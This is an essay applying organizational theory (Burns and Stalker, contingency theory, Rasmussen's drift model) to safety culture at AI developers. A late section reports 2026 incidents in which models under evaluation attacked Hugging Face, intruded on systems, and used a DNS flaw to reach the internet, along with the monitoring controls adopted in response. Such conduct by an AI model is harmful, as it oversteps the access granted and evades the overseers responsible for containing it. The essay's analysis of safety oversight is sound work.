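# Mechanistic and Organic Organizational Structures and the Safety Culture of AI Developers

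## Mechanistic and organic structures, and the three kinds of AI developer

An organization's structure is how its members divide up work, share information and settle who may decide what. Management scholars have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in factories, offices and public agencies, and much of their work contrasts two types. A mechanistic structure has specialized jobs, written rules, a clear chain of command and managers near the top who make the decisions. An organic structure has fluid roles and few written rules. People talk across ranks and departments, and whoever knows most about a problem decides how to handle it.

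Contingency theory is the view that neither mechanistic nor organic structure is best everywhere. According to the theory, an organization does better when its structure fits its circumstances, such as its size, technology and environment. The theory is awkward to test on AI developers, the organizations that train and release AI models, because they differ so much. They include startups with a few dozen staff, divisions of the largest companies in the world, and loose groups of volunteers. If fit matters, a safety procedure that works well in one of them may work badly in another. But hardly anyone has directly studied structure and safety inside AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from other industries and its relevance to AI has to be inferred.

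### The firms Burns and Stalker studied

Burns and Stalker named the two types in *The Management of Innovation* (1961). Tom Burns, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, and George Stalker, a psychologist, studied Scottish and English firms, many of them new to electronics. Some were older Scottish manufacturers that hoped to enter the industry as the markets for their established products shrank. Others had made electronics during the Second World War, often in plants that their owners had put in Scotland to keep them out of range of German bombers. In *Tom Burns*, a memoir of his fellow sociologist, Poggi (2003) describes the question as whether these firms could survive in a peacetime market and which internal arrangements would help them do so.

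Burns relied mainly on taped interviews that were almost conversational. He replayed the tapes repeatedly, listening for hesitations and rephrasings, and he noticed ordinary things such as who talked to whom in the cafeteria. Such evidence is useful for learning how a firm runs from day to day, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much a firm gains from one structure over another.

The organization chart was a bad guide to these firms. Younger employees often had vital technical knowledge, while older colleagues held the rank and expected the rewards. Promoting people for what they knew put senior staff on the defensive. According to Poggi, two kinds of informal group formed around this tension: cliques of people who had done well or expected to, and cabals of people who had failed or expected to. Managers could ease the tension but not end it while the technology kept changing.

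The sociologist Gordon Marshall, who judged the main findings still robust after more than a quarter of a century of further research, emphasizes that the principal influence on how managers behaved was the code of conduct imposed by the chief executive, though he complains that the book gets to this only near the end. So even in an organic firm, the chief executive had a great deal of influence over whether people further down could use what they knew.

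Burns and Stalker summed up each type in a list of eleven characteristics. The table condenses them.

| | Mechanistic structure | Organic structure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Specialized jobs with exact duties and methods, each somewhat remote from the aims of the whole firm | Jobs that follow from the firm's whole situation and change as colleagues deal with one another |
| Authority | A hierarchy in which each superior reconciles the work of the people below | A network in which the best-informed person takes the lead, by consensus |
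| Communication | Mostly up and down, as instructions and decisions | Mostly sideways, and across ranks, as information and advice |
| Knowledge | The full picture only at the top; most prestige for knowing the firm's own ways | Knowledge anywhere in the network; most prestige for expertise that outsiders also value |
| Loyalty | Loyalty to the firm and obedience to superiors as conditions of membership | Commitment to the task and to technical progress ahead of obedience |

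The kind of communication described in the table row is hard to observe through interviews. Burns noticed that when a superior and a subordinate described the same exchange, the superior often called it an instruction and the subordinate called it advice. A researcher who interviews only managers could therefore get a more mechanistic picture than one who interviews their staff.

A mechanistic job description also defines what its holder can ignore. Burns and Stalker treat this as much of its appeal, and as a source of trouble. A design engineer in their study complained that once designers had handed a design to production, people played "tennis games" with the responsibility for whatever went wrong. In an organic firm, at least in principle, nobody can disown a problem in that way, but the demands on each person have no clear limit. Many managers in such firms felt anxious about what they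 were supposed to be doing, and all of them at times wished their jobs were more clearly defined. Organic firms still have a hierarchy. Senior people often take the lead in joint decisions, and shared beliefs about the firm's goals partly take the place of commands.

Burns and Stalker linked the mechanistic type to stable conditions and the organic type to changing ones. Later researchers have tested this claim at length. Burns and Stalker did not think either type was superior in general. They called the pair "a polarity, not a dichotomy", meaning that a firm can sit anywhere between the two ends, move from one towards the other, or use both at once. For example, an AI developer might run its data centers by checklist and let its researchers form their own teams.

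### Taking the scale apart

If a firm can mix mechanistic and organic features, a single score on a scale from one to the other will hide a good deal about its structure. The Aston group, a research team in Birmingham, England, measured several dimensions of structure separately. *Dimensions of Organization Structure* (Pugh, Hickson and colleagues, 1968) compared fifty-two work organizations on scales for sixty-four variables, grouped under five headings. Specialization is how finely an organization divides work into distinct roles. Formalization is how far written rules, procedures and required records govern the work. Centralization is how close to the top of the organization the authority to make decisions lies. Standardization is the use of uniform procedures, and configuration is the shape of the hierarchy.

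The team then looked for variables that rose and fell together, and found four underlying dimensions: "structuring of activities", "concentration of authority", line managers' control of the work, and the size of the support staff. A thick rulebook belonged to the first dimension and a strict hierarchy to the second, whereas if there were one bureaucratic type, the two should have occurred together. Pugh and colleagues concluded that the idea of a single bureaucratic type was no longer useful.

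Hinings and colleagues repeated the study on nine manufacturers and found much the same split. Specialization, formalization and standardization formed one group of variables, which were associated with size. Centralization and lack of autonomy formed another, which were associated with dependence on other organizations. The sample is small, but if the pattern carries over to AI, a startup should add written rules as it hires, while decisions at a developer that depends on a parent company or a dominant investor should move to higher levels, whatever the developer's size.

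The sociologist Peter Blau's study of fifty-three American government employment agencies gives the clearest example of organizations with many rules and dispersed authority. Wagner (2021), in *Dimensional research on organization structure*, reports that Blau found the more formalized agencies were also more decentralized. The likely reason is that written rules can replace direct supervision. Once a handbook limits the mistakes a local official can make, head office can let that official decide.

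Blau's agencies do not represent organizations in general. Wagner pooled 346 correlations from 155 publications and found that the average correlation between formalization and decentralization, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about zero, both in work published up to 1997 and in work published since. Knowing that a firm has many written rules therefore barely helps predict how centralized its decisions are. Organizations with more standardized procedures did tend to be less decentralized, with a correlation of −0.31 in samples published since 1998, but there were only five such samples.

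Wagner's broader result weakens the case for the two types. Across all the pairs of dimensions he examined, the average correlation fell from 0.24 in the older work to 0.04 in the newer, and he concludes that this line of research has lost its theoretical foundation. That seems right about bureaucracy as a package, but each dimension is still worth asking about separately at an AI developer. A company could have detailed written rules that let any evaluator halt a release and that specify the grounds and the record required. It would be highly formalized, with the decision held far below the top. A company whose founder approves every launch by word of mouth would be informal but highly centralized. Calling it "organic" because it has no rulebook would miss its most important feature, which is that one person decides every launch.

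Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organization's daily work. The term came into use after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. *Safety Culture* (1991), written by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes it as a matter of attitudes as well as structure, and it has been hard to measure from the start. A high-reliability organization runs dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI practitioners could learn from past disasters, adds that such organizations can stay safe even with components they know to be unreliable, as long as people actively manage the weak points.

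The IAEA report calls for strong lines of authority and documented duties, which are mechanistic features. It also calls for staff with a questioning attitude, which fits the organic type better.

### Startups, divisions and collectives

AI developers differ in size, ownership, how people come to work for them and who controls the release of a model. Sorting them on those four points gives three forms. *Structure in 5's* (Mintzberg, 1980) helps to describe what tends to happen inside each. It draws on two decades of research to describe five "configurations", each with its own way of coordinating work. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg offered them as pure types and warned that every sentence in his descriptions was an overstatement.

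A startup is a young, independent company that may employ ten people or several hundred. Founders and investors own it, employees often hold shares, and the founders or a small leadership group decide when to release a model. This is close to Mintzberg's *simple structure*, which has few rules and few support staff, and in which the chief executive makes all the important decisions. Mintzberg classifies this structure as organic because nobody standardizes the work, even though it is highly centralized. Burns and Stalker, by contrast, argue that authority in an organic firm moves to whoever knows most.

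Mintzberg also thought the simple structure needed a business that one person could fully grasp and a technology that was not very sophisticated. Training a large AI model does not fit this description well. He argued that when the technology is hard to understand, senior managers have to hand technical decisions to specialists. In a fast-changing field, the result is an *adhocracy*, in which small project teams of experts from different specialties coordinate by talking to one another, and power is spread unevenly among the teams. Adhocracies tend to be young, and many turn into bureaucracies as they age. OpenAI and Anthropic both began small but have long been too large to be startups in the ordinary sense, so it is useful to ask which habits companies like these kept as they grew.

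An AI division is part of a larger technology company, as Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. The division may have hundreds or thousands of staff, and the parent many times more. Shareholders own the parent, and the staff work for the parent or one of its subsidiaries. A release may need approval from people outside the division, such as lawyers, security staff and the heads of the products that will use the model. Mintzberg's *divisionalized form* describes the relation between parent and division. Headquarters lets each division run itself but holds it to performance targets. This requires goals that headquarters can quantify, and Mintzberg thought that requirement pushed divisions towards rules and central control.

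Mintzberg had in mind large, mature companies in fairly stable markets. An AI division is less typical because its research teams resemble an adhocracy, yet headquarters wants figures from them. Users and revenue are easier to count than harms that never happened, so targets could plausibly draw attention away from safety. This is an inference from Mintzberg's account, and he did not study it.

An open-source collective is a group of largely voluntary contributors who build and publish AI models, data or tools without a common employer. EleutherAI began this way in 2020, among volunteers on a chat server. A collective's size is hard to state because people come and go. Nobody owns it the way founders own a startup, although a foundation or sponsor may pay for computers and a few salaries. No manager can dismiss a volunteer, and the maintainers, who look after the shared files, can at most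 withdraw access. Whoever can publish from the collective's accounts controls release, and in practice so does anyone with a copy of the work.

Mintzberg's types fit collectives least well, because he assumed an employer with top managers. Members of a collective coordinate by talking informally, as in an adhocracy. They may also rely on shared norms and a sense of mission to hold them together, as in the "missionary" configuration that Mintzberg raised as a possible sixth type at the end of his paper.

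A collective is different from a company that publishes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone needs in order to run it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but its employees built them and its managers chose the date. "Open" describes the models in this case, not the organization that built them. Once weights are published, neither a company nor a collective can recall the copies. The two differ much more before publication, when a regulator or a worried employee knows whom to contact at a company because it has a payroll, a chain of command and a legal identity, all of which a collective may lack.

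### A worrying result the evening before a release

Suppose an evaluator, someone who tests models for dangerous behavior, finishes the last batch of tests at seven in the evening, and the model is due for release at nine the next morning. In four of fifty attempts, the model gave real help with a cyberattack, which it had refused in every earlier test. The result may reflect a faulty test or a real danger. The two versions below apply Burns and Stalker's descriptions to this invented case.

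At a mechanistic developer, the evaluator fills in an incident form and tells her manager. The manager tells the head of safety, who tells the executive with authority over releases. Few people hear of the result. The executive decides, perhaps with a committee whose members are listed in writing. By morning there is a signed, numbered report with a severity rating, and an investigator could later work out who knew what.

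This process can fail even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose an evaluator must record on a form whether the model helped in more than ten percent of attempts. It helped in four of fifty, or eight percent, so the evaluator ticks "below threshold", two people countersign, and the release goes ahead. The behavior is worrying because it is new, but the form has no box for that. The evaluator may also file the form and treat the problem as somebody else's, after which people pass it back and forth.

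In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are vulnerable to this kind of failure. They use the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that an organization can carry out its safety processes in full and still have a catastrophe. These cases are a reason not to treat complete safety records as proof of safety. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because the comparison leaves out the many organizations that followed their procedures and had no accident.

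In an organic developer, the evaluator posts the result in a team chat, and thirty people read it within minutes. The engineer who trained the model suggests an explanation, and someone reruns the test with different wording. By ten o'clock the people who understand the problem best are working on it, whatever their rank, and they decide together what to do. This is a large advantage over a mechanistic developer's form when nobody anticipated the result, but the only record is a long chat thread.

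The problem here is that nobody clearly has the authority to stop the launch. Around midnight some people stop replying, and the others take their silence for agreement. A senior researcher thinks the test is faulty, and the group accepts this because senior staff usually take the lead. Everyone in the thread has worked for months towards the launch and believes in the technology, so production pressure (the push from deadlines, costs or rivals to keep work moving even if that means taking less care) arises without any order from above. No one writes down why the argument ended as it did, so the same argument starts again at the next release. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that the difference lies in whether an organization has agreed in advance to treat a given concern as decisive, so that staff need not argue about it each time. The paper adds that such an agreement holds only if the organization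 has already accepted a short-term loss in order to avoid a catastrophe.

A developer could combine mechanistic and organic structures. After a model shows a new dangerous behavior, a written rule might block any release until a named person approves it in writing, while anyone who can help is free to discuss what the result means. That looks like the better design in this one case, though no study of AI developers has tested it.

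Much also depends on whether the evaluator speaks up at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published safety documents of twelve AI companies, gave eight of them 10% or less for building a risk culture among staff. Commitments to protect people who raise concerns varied widely, with Anthropic's and G42's arguably the strongest. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company whose document says little might still listen well when an evaluator raises a concern.

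How an evaluator can get a launch delayed the night before depends on the kind of developer. In a small startup, the evaluator can probably go straight to the founder, which is fast but leaves the decision to one person who badly wants to launch. In a division of a large company, the result may have to leave the division before it reaches someone who can delay a product. However, Mintzberg observed that organizations in a crisis tend to pull decisions to the top and suspend their standard procedures for a while, so a large company could act like a startup for one night, with a phone call to the chief executive replacing the committee. In a collective, the evaluator might persuade every maintainer to wait, and a single contributor who disagreed and had a copy of the weights could still release the model.

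## Environmental turbulence and the claim that structure must fit it

During the 1960s and 1970s, other researchers turned Burns and Stalker's link between changing conditions and organic structure into a general theory and tried to test it. Nearly all the tests measured profit, growth or innovation. The theory seems to imply that AI developers should be organic, because their technology changes from month to month, but a structure that helps a developer invent things quickly may be poor at keeping it from releasing something dangerous.

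### The argument in four steps

1. Environments differ in turbulence. Technology, competitors and rules change faster and less predictably in some than in others.
2. In a turbulent environment, people learn much of what they need to know only while doing the work, because nobody could have planned for it.
3. Mechanistic and organic structures handle such information differently.
4. So an organization performs better when its structure fits the turbulence around it.

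In *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973), the management scholar Jay Galbraith explained why uncertainty strains a hierarchy. He defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information an organization already has. When the gap is small, managers can settle most matters in advance with rules and refer exceptions up the hierarchy to someone with a wider view. This works while exceptions are rare. A head of safety who hears about one strange test result a month can give it a day's thought. If she hears about thirty a week, they pile up, and the people who ran the tests wait for answers they could have worked out among themselves. An organic structure avoids this delay by letting them talk to one another directly.

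Galbraith also described remedies other than sideways communication. A company can buy better information systems, give each team everything it needs to work alone, or accept what he called slack, such as later deadlines and lower targets. Slack matters a good deal for AI developers because it lets an organization respond to turbulence by slowing down without changing its structure.

The last step is the weakest where safety is concerned. It assumes that organizations fail because information doesn't reach the right people. At the hypothetical organic developer, the evaluator's result reached the right people immediately, but nobody had clear authority to act on it.

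### What counts as turbulence

Fred Emery and Eric Trist, social scientists at the Tavistock Institute in London, brought the word "turbulent" into the study of organizations with *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* (1965). They described four kinds of environment. In the two calmest, opportunities and dangers hardly change, and are either scattered at random or clustered. In the third, similar organizations compete and each has to guess what the others will do. In the fourth, the turbulent field, change also comes from the surroundings that all the competitors share. Emery and Trist attributed this turbulence to three conditions that also fairly describe AI in 2026: organizations so large that their actions set off further changes, closer ties between business and the rest of society (including regulation), and a growing reliance on research.

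Robert Duncan sought to measure environmental uncertainty in *Characteristics of Organizational Environments and Perceived Environmental Uncertainty* (1972) by questioning twenty-two decision-making groups in three manufacturing firms and three research and development organizations. He scored each group's environment as simple or complex, depending on how many factors its members had to consider, and as static or dynamic, depending on how much those factors changed. Groups in complex, dynamic environments felt the most uncertainty, and change contributed more to that uncertainty than complexity did. Because Duncan measured perceptions, two teams in the same company could report quite different amounts of turbulence.

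In *Dimensions of Organizational Task Environments* (1984), Gregory Dess and Donald Beard instead used industry statistics to compare fifty-two manufacturing industries on three dimensions: munificence (how much growth an environment can support), complexity, and dynamism. They measured dynamism by how erratically figures such as sales varied around their trend, so an industry that grew by a steady 50 percent every year would count as high in munificence but low in dynamism. This measure is a poor fit for AI, because a developer whose revenue climbed steeply and smoothly would score low on dynamism even if its models kept behaving in ways its own staff didn't expect.

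"Turbulent" can mean fast, unpredictable, complicated or merely stressful. The simulation described below shows that it matters which of these a study measured.

### Factories, plastics and containers

The industrial sociologist Joan Woodward related companies' structures to their technology. According to Pocketbook's *Joan Woodward*, a short biography, she examined the structures of 100 manufacturing companies in south-east Essex and first published the results in a 1958 pamphlet, *Management and Technology*. She sorted the companies by how they produced things: single units and small batches, mass production, or continuous processes such as oil refining. Each group had a typical structure, which its successful firms tended to share. According to the table of her findings in MDWiki's *Joan Woodward*, mass production went with a mechanistic structure, while unit production and continuous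 processes went with an organic one.

The process plants had the most levels of management and the highest ratio of managers to workers, yet Woodward classed them as organic. A tall hierarchy therefore doesn't prove that a structure is mechanistic. Woodward compared firms in one district at one time, so her evidence can't establish that structure caused their success. Success can also give managers the freedom to organize a firm as they like.

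In *Organization and environment* (1967), Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School studied ten American organizations, of which six made plastics, two made packaged foods and two made containers. Plastics had the most uncertain environment and containers the most stable. They looked at two properties of each organization, differentiation and integration. Differentiation is how much departments differ in their goals, their sense of time and their formality. For example, researchers may plan years ahead and follow few rules, while production staff plan days ahead and follow many. Integration is how well the departments work together despite those differences.

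The successful plastics firms were highly differentiated and highly integrated. Successful container firms were less differentiated, presumably because their departments faced more similar conditions. *Lessons from Paul R Lawrence and Jay W Lorsch*, a modern summary of the book, adds that in the more successful organizations, the staff whose job was to bring departments together owed their influence more to competence and knowledge than to formal position.

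Ten organizations are too few to settle much, and their economic results are not evidence about accidents. But the study usefully changed the question. Burns and Stalker had mostly asked how organic a firm should be, while Lawrence and Lorsch found that parts of one firm face different environments, so each part may need its own structure. At an AI developer, the team looking for a new training method and the team guarding the model weights do different work, and there is no obvious reason to organize them alike.

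### Fit as a formula

A simple way to write down the idea of fit is:

P = P₀ − b(S − a − cE)²

P is performance, S is how organic the structure is, and E is turbulence. P₀ is the best performance an organization can reach, and b is a positive number that sets how much misfit lowers performance. Performance peaks when S = a + cE, so a is the best value of S when there is no turbulence, and c is how much that value changes with each extra unit of turbulence. Contingency theorists who follow Burns and Stalker expect c to be positive. If c were zero, the same structure would be best at every level of turbulence.

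Multiplying out the square gives:

P = P₀ − ba² + 2abS − 2abcE − bS² − bc²E² + 2bcSE

Many studies test the last term. Researchers collect data on many organizations, fit a regression that includes S multiplied by E, and check whether the coefficient of that product, 2bc in this formula, is above zero. A positive coefficient means that an additional unit of organic structure does more good, or less harm, as turbulence rises. If the regression leaves out the squared terms, a positive coefficient does not show that each level of turbulence has a best structure, because the benefit of organic structure might instead keep growing.

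The formula has only one P, but people care about at least two kinds of performance in an AI developer, including innovation and safety. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that S and E both run from 0 to 10 and that a developer faces turbulence of 8. Let P₀ be 100, b be 2 and a be 2 for both kinds of performance, and let c be 0.75 for innovation and 0.25 for safety. The best structure is then 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 8 for innovation and 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4 for safety.

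| Structure (S) | Innovation | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 100 | 84 |
| 6 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 8 | 100 | 68 | 84 |

A company that cares equally about innovation and safety should choose 6. A company whose customers and investors reward only innovation will move to 8 and lose 32 points of safety, perhaps without noticing. The two best structures are 0.5E apart, so the gap widens as turbulence grows. In a calm environment, where E is 0, both outcomes are best at 2 and the conflict disappears.

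In this example, the product term is positive for both outcomes, 3 for innovation and 1 for safety. A researcher who studied either outcome would correctly report that turbulence favors organic structure. But a company that chose its structure based on the innovation study would still be badly organized for safety.

Lawrence and Lorsch suggest a solution, since different parts of a company can have different values of S. Research could have an S of 8 and release decisions an S of 4. The company would then depend on the people who carry information between the two, which is why integration matters as much as differentiation.

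### A simulation of rules in a changing market

The formula assumes that turbulence is one quantity. In *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*, Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009) split it into four and tested each separately in computer simulations. Velocity is how fast new opportunities arrive, complexity is how many things a firm must get right to seize one, ambiguity is how often managers misread one, and unpredictability is how little pattern there is in the flow of opportunities.

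Each opportunity in the simulation is a string of ten ones and zeros. The firm responds with a rule, which is a string of the same length with some positions left blank. A rule with six positions filled in has a structure score of 6. The firm improvises by guessing each blank, with an even chance of being right. If enough of its ten actions match the opportunity, it receives a payoff. Improvising uses more attention than following a rule, and attention is limited, so a firm that improvises a lot can attempt fewer things. Davis and colleagues ran each setting 30 or 50 times, for 200 steps each, and averaged the results.

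In the baseline experiment, performance peaked at a structure score of 3 out of 10. It fell steeply below that score and gradually above it, so having too many rules hurt a firm less than having too few. A firm with a lot of structure misses unusual opportunities but saves attention, while a firm with very little wastes most of its attention on bad guesses.

Of the four kinds of turbulence, only unpredictability changed the best amount of structure, shifting it towards fewer rules. Higher velocity raised performance, while greater complexity and ambiguity lowered it. Ambiguity also widened the range of structures that did about equally well. In predictable markets many amounts of structure worked about equally well, but in unpredictable ones a firm did badly if it had slightly more or less structure than the optimum.

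Davis and colleagues also offer a short formula for these results. If x is the amount of structure and u is unpredictability, performance is ln(ux)/(ux), which peaks when x = e/u, where e is about 2.72. Doubling unpredictability halves the best amount of structure. When u is 1, the best x is about 2.7. A firm at x = 10, which is far too structured, still gets 63% of the peak performance, but a firm at x = 1 gets none. The formula is only a rough guide because it gives the same peak performance for every value of u, whereas in the simulation firms in unpredictable markets captured fewer opportunities even at their best.

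For AI developers, the distinction between speed and unpredictability matters most. In this simulation, speed alone was no reason to have fewer rules, though people often justify informal working by saying that the field moves too fast for them. If a developer releases a model every few weeks and the same checks apply each time, those checks are well suited to rules, even on a tight schedule. Davis and colleagues advise young firms to add structure quickly in every kind of market.

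The simulation is seriously limited as a guide to safety because no failure in it can be catastrophic. A firm that fails loses some attention and one payoff, then moves on to the next opportunity. Davis and colleagues found that more structure eliminated large mistakes in predictable markets, and they suggest this is why nuclear plants and aircraft carriers can have extensive rules with little downside. In highly unpredictable markets, large mistakes occurred at every level of structure, including the best one. If that holds for AI, no choice of structure will prevent all large mistakes, so developers also need ways to limit the damage.

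### Mixed tests, and managers who choose

Studies of real organizations have supported contingency theory less than its popularity would suggest. In *The Relevance of the Structural-Contingency Model for Organizational Effectiveness* (1975), Johannes Pennings compared the markets of retail brokerage offices, including how competitive and changeable they were, with how the offices organized decisions and power. Structure was strongly related to performance, but the match between structure and market added much less. This suggests that some structures work better almost everywhere, which is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts.

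In *Problems with Contingency Theory* (1981), Claudia Bird Schoonhoven complained that the theorists had never said exactly what they meant. Words such as "fit" and "appropriate" could stand for several mathematical relationships, each of which needs a different test. She tested some of them on the operating rooms of seventeen hospitals and found that some structural features helped when uncertainty was high and did harm when it was low. Similarly, in the formula above, making an organization more organic helps when S is below a + cE and hurts when S is above it, so a researcher who looks for one overall effect may find none.

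Her study deserves more attention than its size would usually justify, because it measured how surgical patients fared, adjusted for how ill they had been. That outcome is much closer to safety than profit is. Seventeen hospitals are too few to establish a general rule, but the study is some evidence that the best structure for avoiding harm also depends on uncertainty.

Null results are hard to interpret in any case. If every firm in a sample had already found its best structure, all of them would perform at P₀, and a researcher would see no benefit from fit even if the theory were correct. But if researchers can explain null results this way, they need some other test that could show the theory to be wrong.

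John Child raised a different objection in *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance* (1972), arguing that the environment does not determine structure because managers have choices. They decide which markets to enter, and a large company can influence the market it is in. They also set the company's performance standards, and may accept somewhat lower profits to keep a structure they like. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, count the conflict between environmental constraint and managerial choice among the field's central debates, and think a scholar can keep both views without declaring one correct.

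In *The Contingency Theory of Organizations* (2001), Lex Donaldson, a persistent defender of the theory, replies that managers are constrained because a misfit eventually lowers performance, and they then change the structure to recover. This is plausible for profit, which a company measures every quarter, but much less so for rare disasters. A developer with the wrong structure for safety might go years without an accident, and its managers would see good results and conclude that the structure was fine. Child's point therefore has more force for safety than for profit, because managers have more freedom to choose badly when the correction may come only after a catastrophe.

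### Novelty and pressure

Turbulence produces novel problems, which people can solve more easily if they are free to improvise. Contingency theorists have mostly studied this effect, but turbulence also creates production pressure. When a rival may release a better model next month, every extra week of testing feels harder to justify.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the second effect in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the company fails economically. Past the second, the workload becomes unbearable. The third is the boundary of safe performance, and crossing it may cause an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push away from economic failure and workers look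 for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move people towards the safety boundary.

When somebody at a dangerous plant bypasses one layer of protection, usually nothing happens at first. The other layers still hold, so the shortcut appears harmless. Meanwhile, people in other departments are taking their own shortcuts. Before a car ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, the people responsible for its design, berth, passenger numbers and timetable had each made decisions that reduced the margin of safety. None of them could see how all these decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if the final mistake had not set off such an accident, another would have done so later.

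Rasmussen drew on court reports from Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Like the disasters that Barkett and colleagues chose, this sample includes no organizations that stayed safe. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later presented a simulation of his model that reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that his account is internally consistent, but because it uses his assumptions, it adds little evidence that real companies behave this way.

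Rasmussen thought that command from the top could work in a stable society but was inadequate when technology changes quickly, a view he shares with Burns and Stalker. He also doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people under pressure use them up. Campaigns for safety culture can counter the drift, but only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to identify the boundary of safe operation explicitly, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them learn how to operate near it, rather than add more rules from above.

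Turbulence could therefore make the best structure for safety either more organic or more mechanistic. Novelty is a reason to make a developer more organic, but pressure is a reason to fix some limits before people have a deadline to meet. In the invented example, c was 0.25 for safety, which could be split into 0.75 for novelty minus 0.5 for pressure. If pressure had the larger effect, c would be negative, and a more turbulent environment would call for a more mechanistic structure. No one has measured these quantities at an AI developer. Pressure probably also lowers P₀, so that even a perfectly organized developer would be less safe in a race than outside one.

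### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI developers release models quickly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, that Google DeepMind had just released its fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic had announced a new flagship nine days earlier, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is mostly what Davis and colleagues call velocity. Events inside the laboratories that summer are stronger evidence of unpredictability.

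In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Liu (刘, 2026) adds in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models during tests the same month. In early August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had taken unauthorized actions on the internet in a routine evaluation. A written procedure for release tests would have helped little, because these incidents began during testing, before release.

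On August 7, OpenAI then said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18 it published a fuller explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as its two reasons. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models for two weeks. Liu reports that some of this work had resumed by then but that the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

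A second pause came a month later, after experimental models used a flaw in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach outside services. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* says the pause lasted eleven days and ended on October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal use of the company's most advanced models had both resumed, which implies that this time the company had halted internal use as well as training. Under a new rule described in Campbell's (2026) *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, frontier models may no longer reach the internet during training.

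OpenAI did face novelty, then, and responded partly by adding structure. After the August pause, a new monitoring system had to raise an alert within thirty minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involved tools and models above a certain capability. The October rule is simpler still. Both sets of requirements are closer to Rasmussen's explicit boundaries than to the loose consultation of an organic firm. Contingency theorists could reasonably answer that people first had to work out what had gone wrong, and that they may have done so quite informally. Public accounts aren't detailed enough to tell.

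OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Liu reports that its revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed, since Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was above $11.5 billion. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitored. Computing was scarce, and in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports both that shortage and Astra's launch, which had taken place by September 11. OpenAI therefore released the model at most about five weeks after announcing that it was slowing the model.

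None of this proves that OpenAI drifted in the way Rasmussen described. The company stopped its most important work twice, as one would hope if commercial pressure had not overridden safety. But the second escape came only weeks after the company had announced its new safeguards, and outsiders have only the company's word for why it stopped. As Liu notes, some observers suspected that safety might become a convenient excuse for pausing a training run that was going badly, and outsiders could not easily tell the difference.

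### Can a developer slow its own environment?

Child thought that large companies could shape their environments. AI developers do so constantly, since each developer's releases are part of the others' environment. They can clearly make that environment change faster, but slowing it down is harder because a developer that stops training removes only its own contribution.

Anthropic gave roughly this argument in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had committed it to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the third version, the company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research on leading models. It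 promised instead to publish safety goals and report regularly on risk.

Critics were not persuaded. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web reported it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the February decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all object for the same reason. The signatures are evidence of distrust, but they do not settle whether a unilateral pause would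 work.

Anthropic's claim about the outside environment is well supported. If one of five equally active developers stops, four-fifths of the releases continue, and the company that stopped still has to deal with them. But a pause also affects the company internally. Much of the novelty that troubled OpenAI came from its own models, and when it stopped training them, its staff had time to understand the ones they already had. That time is slack in Galbraith's sense, and a developer can create it alone. Production pressure continues during a pause and may well grow as rivals catch up.

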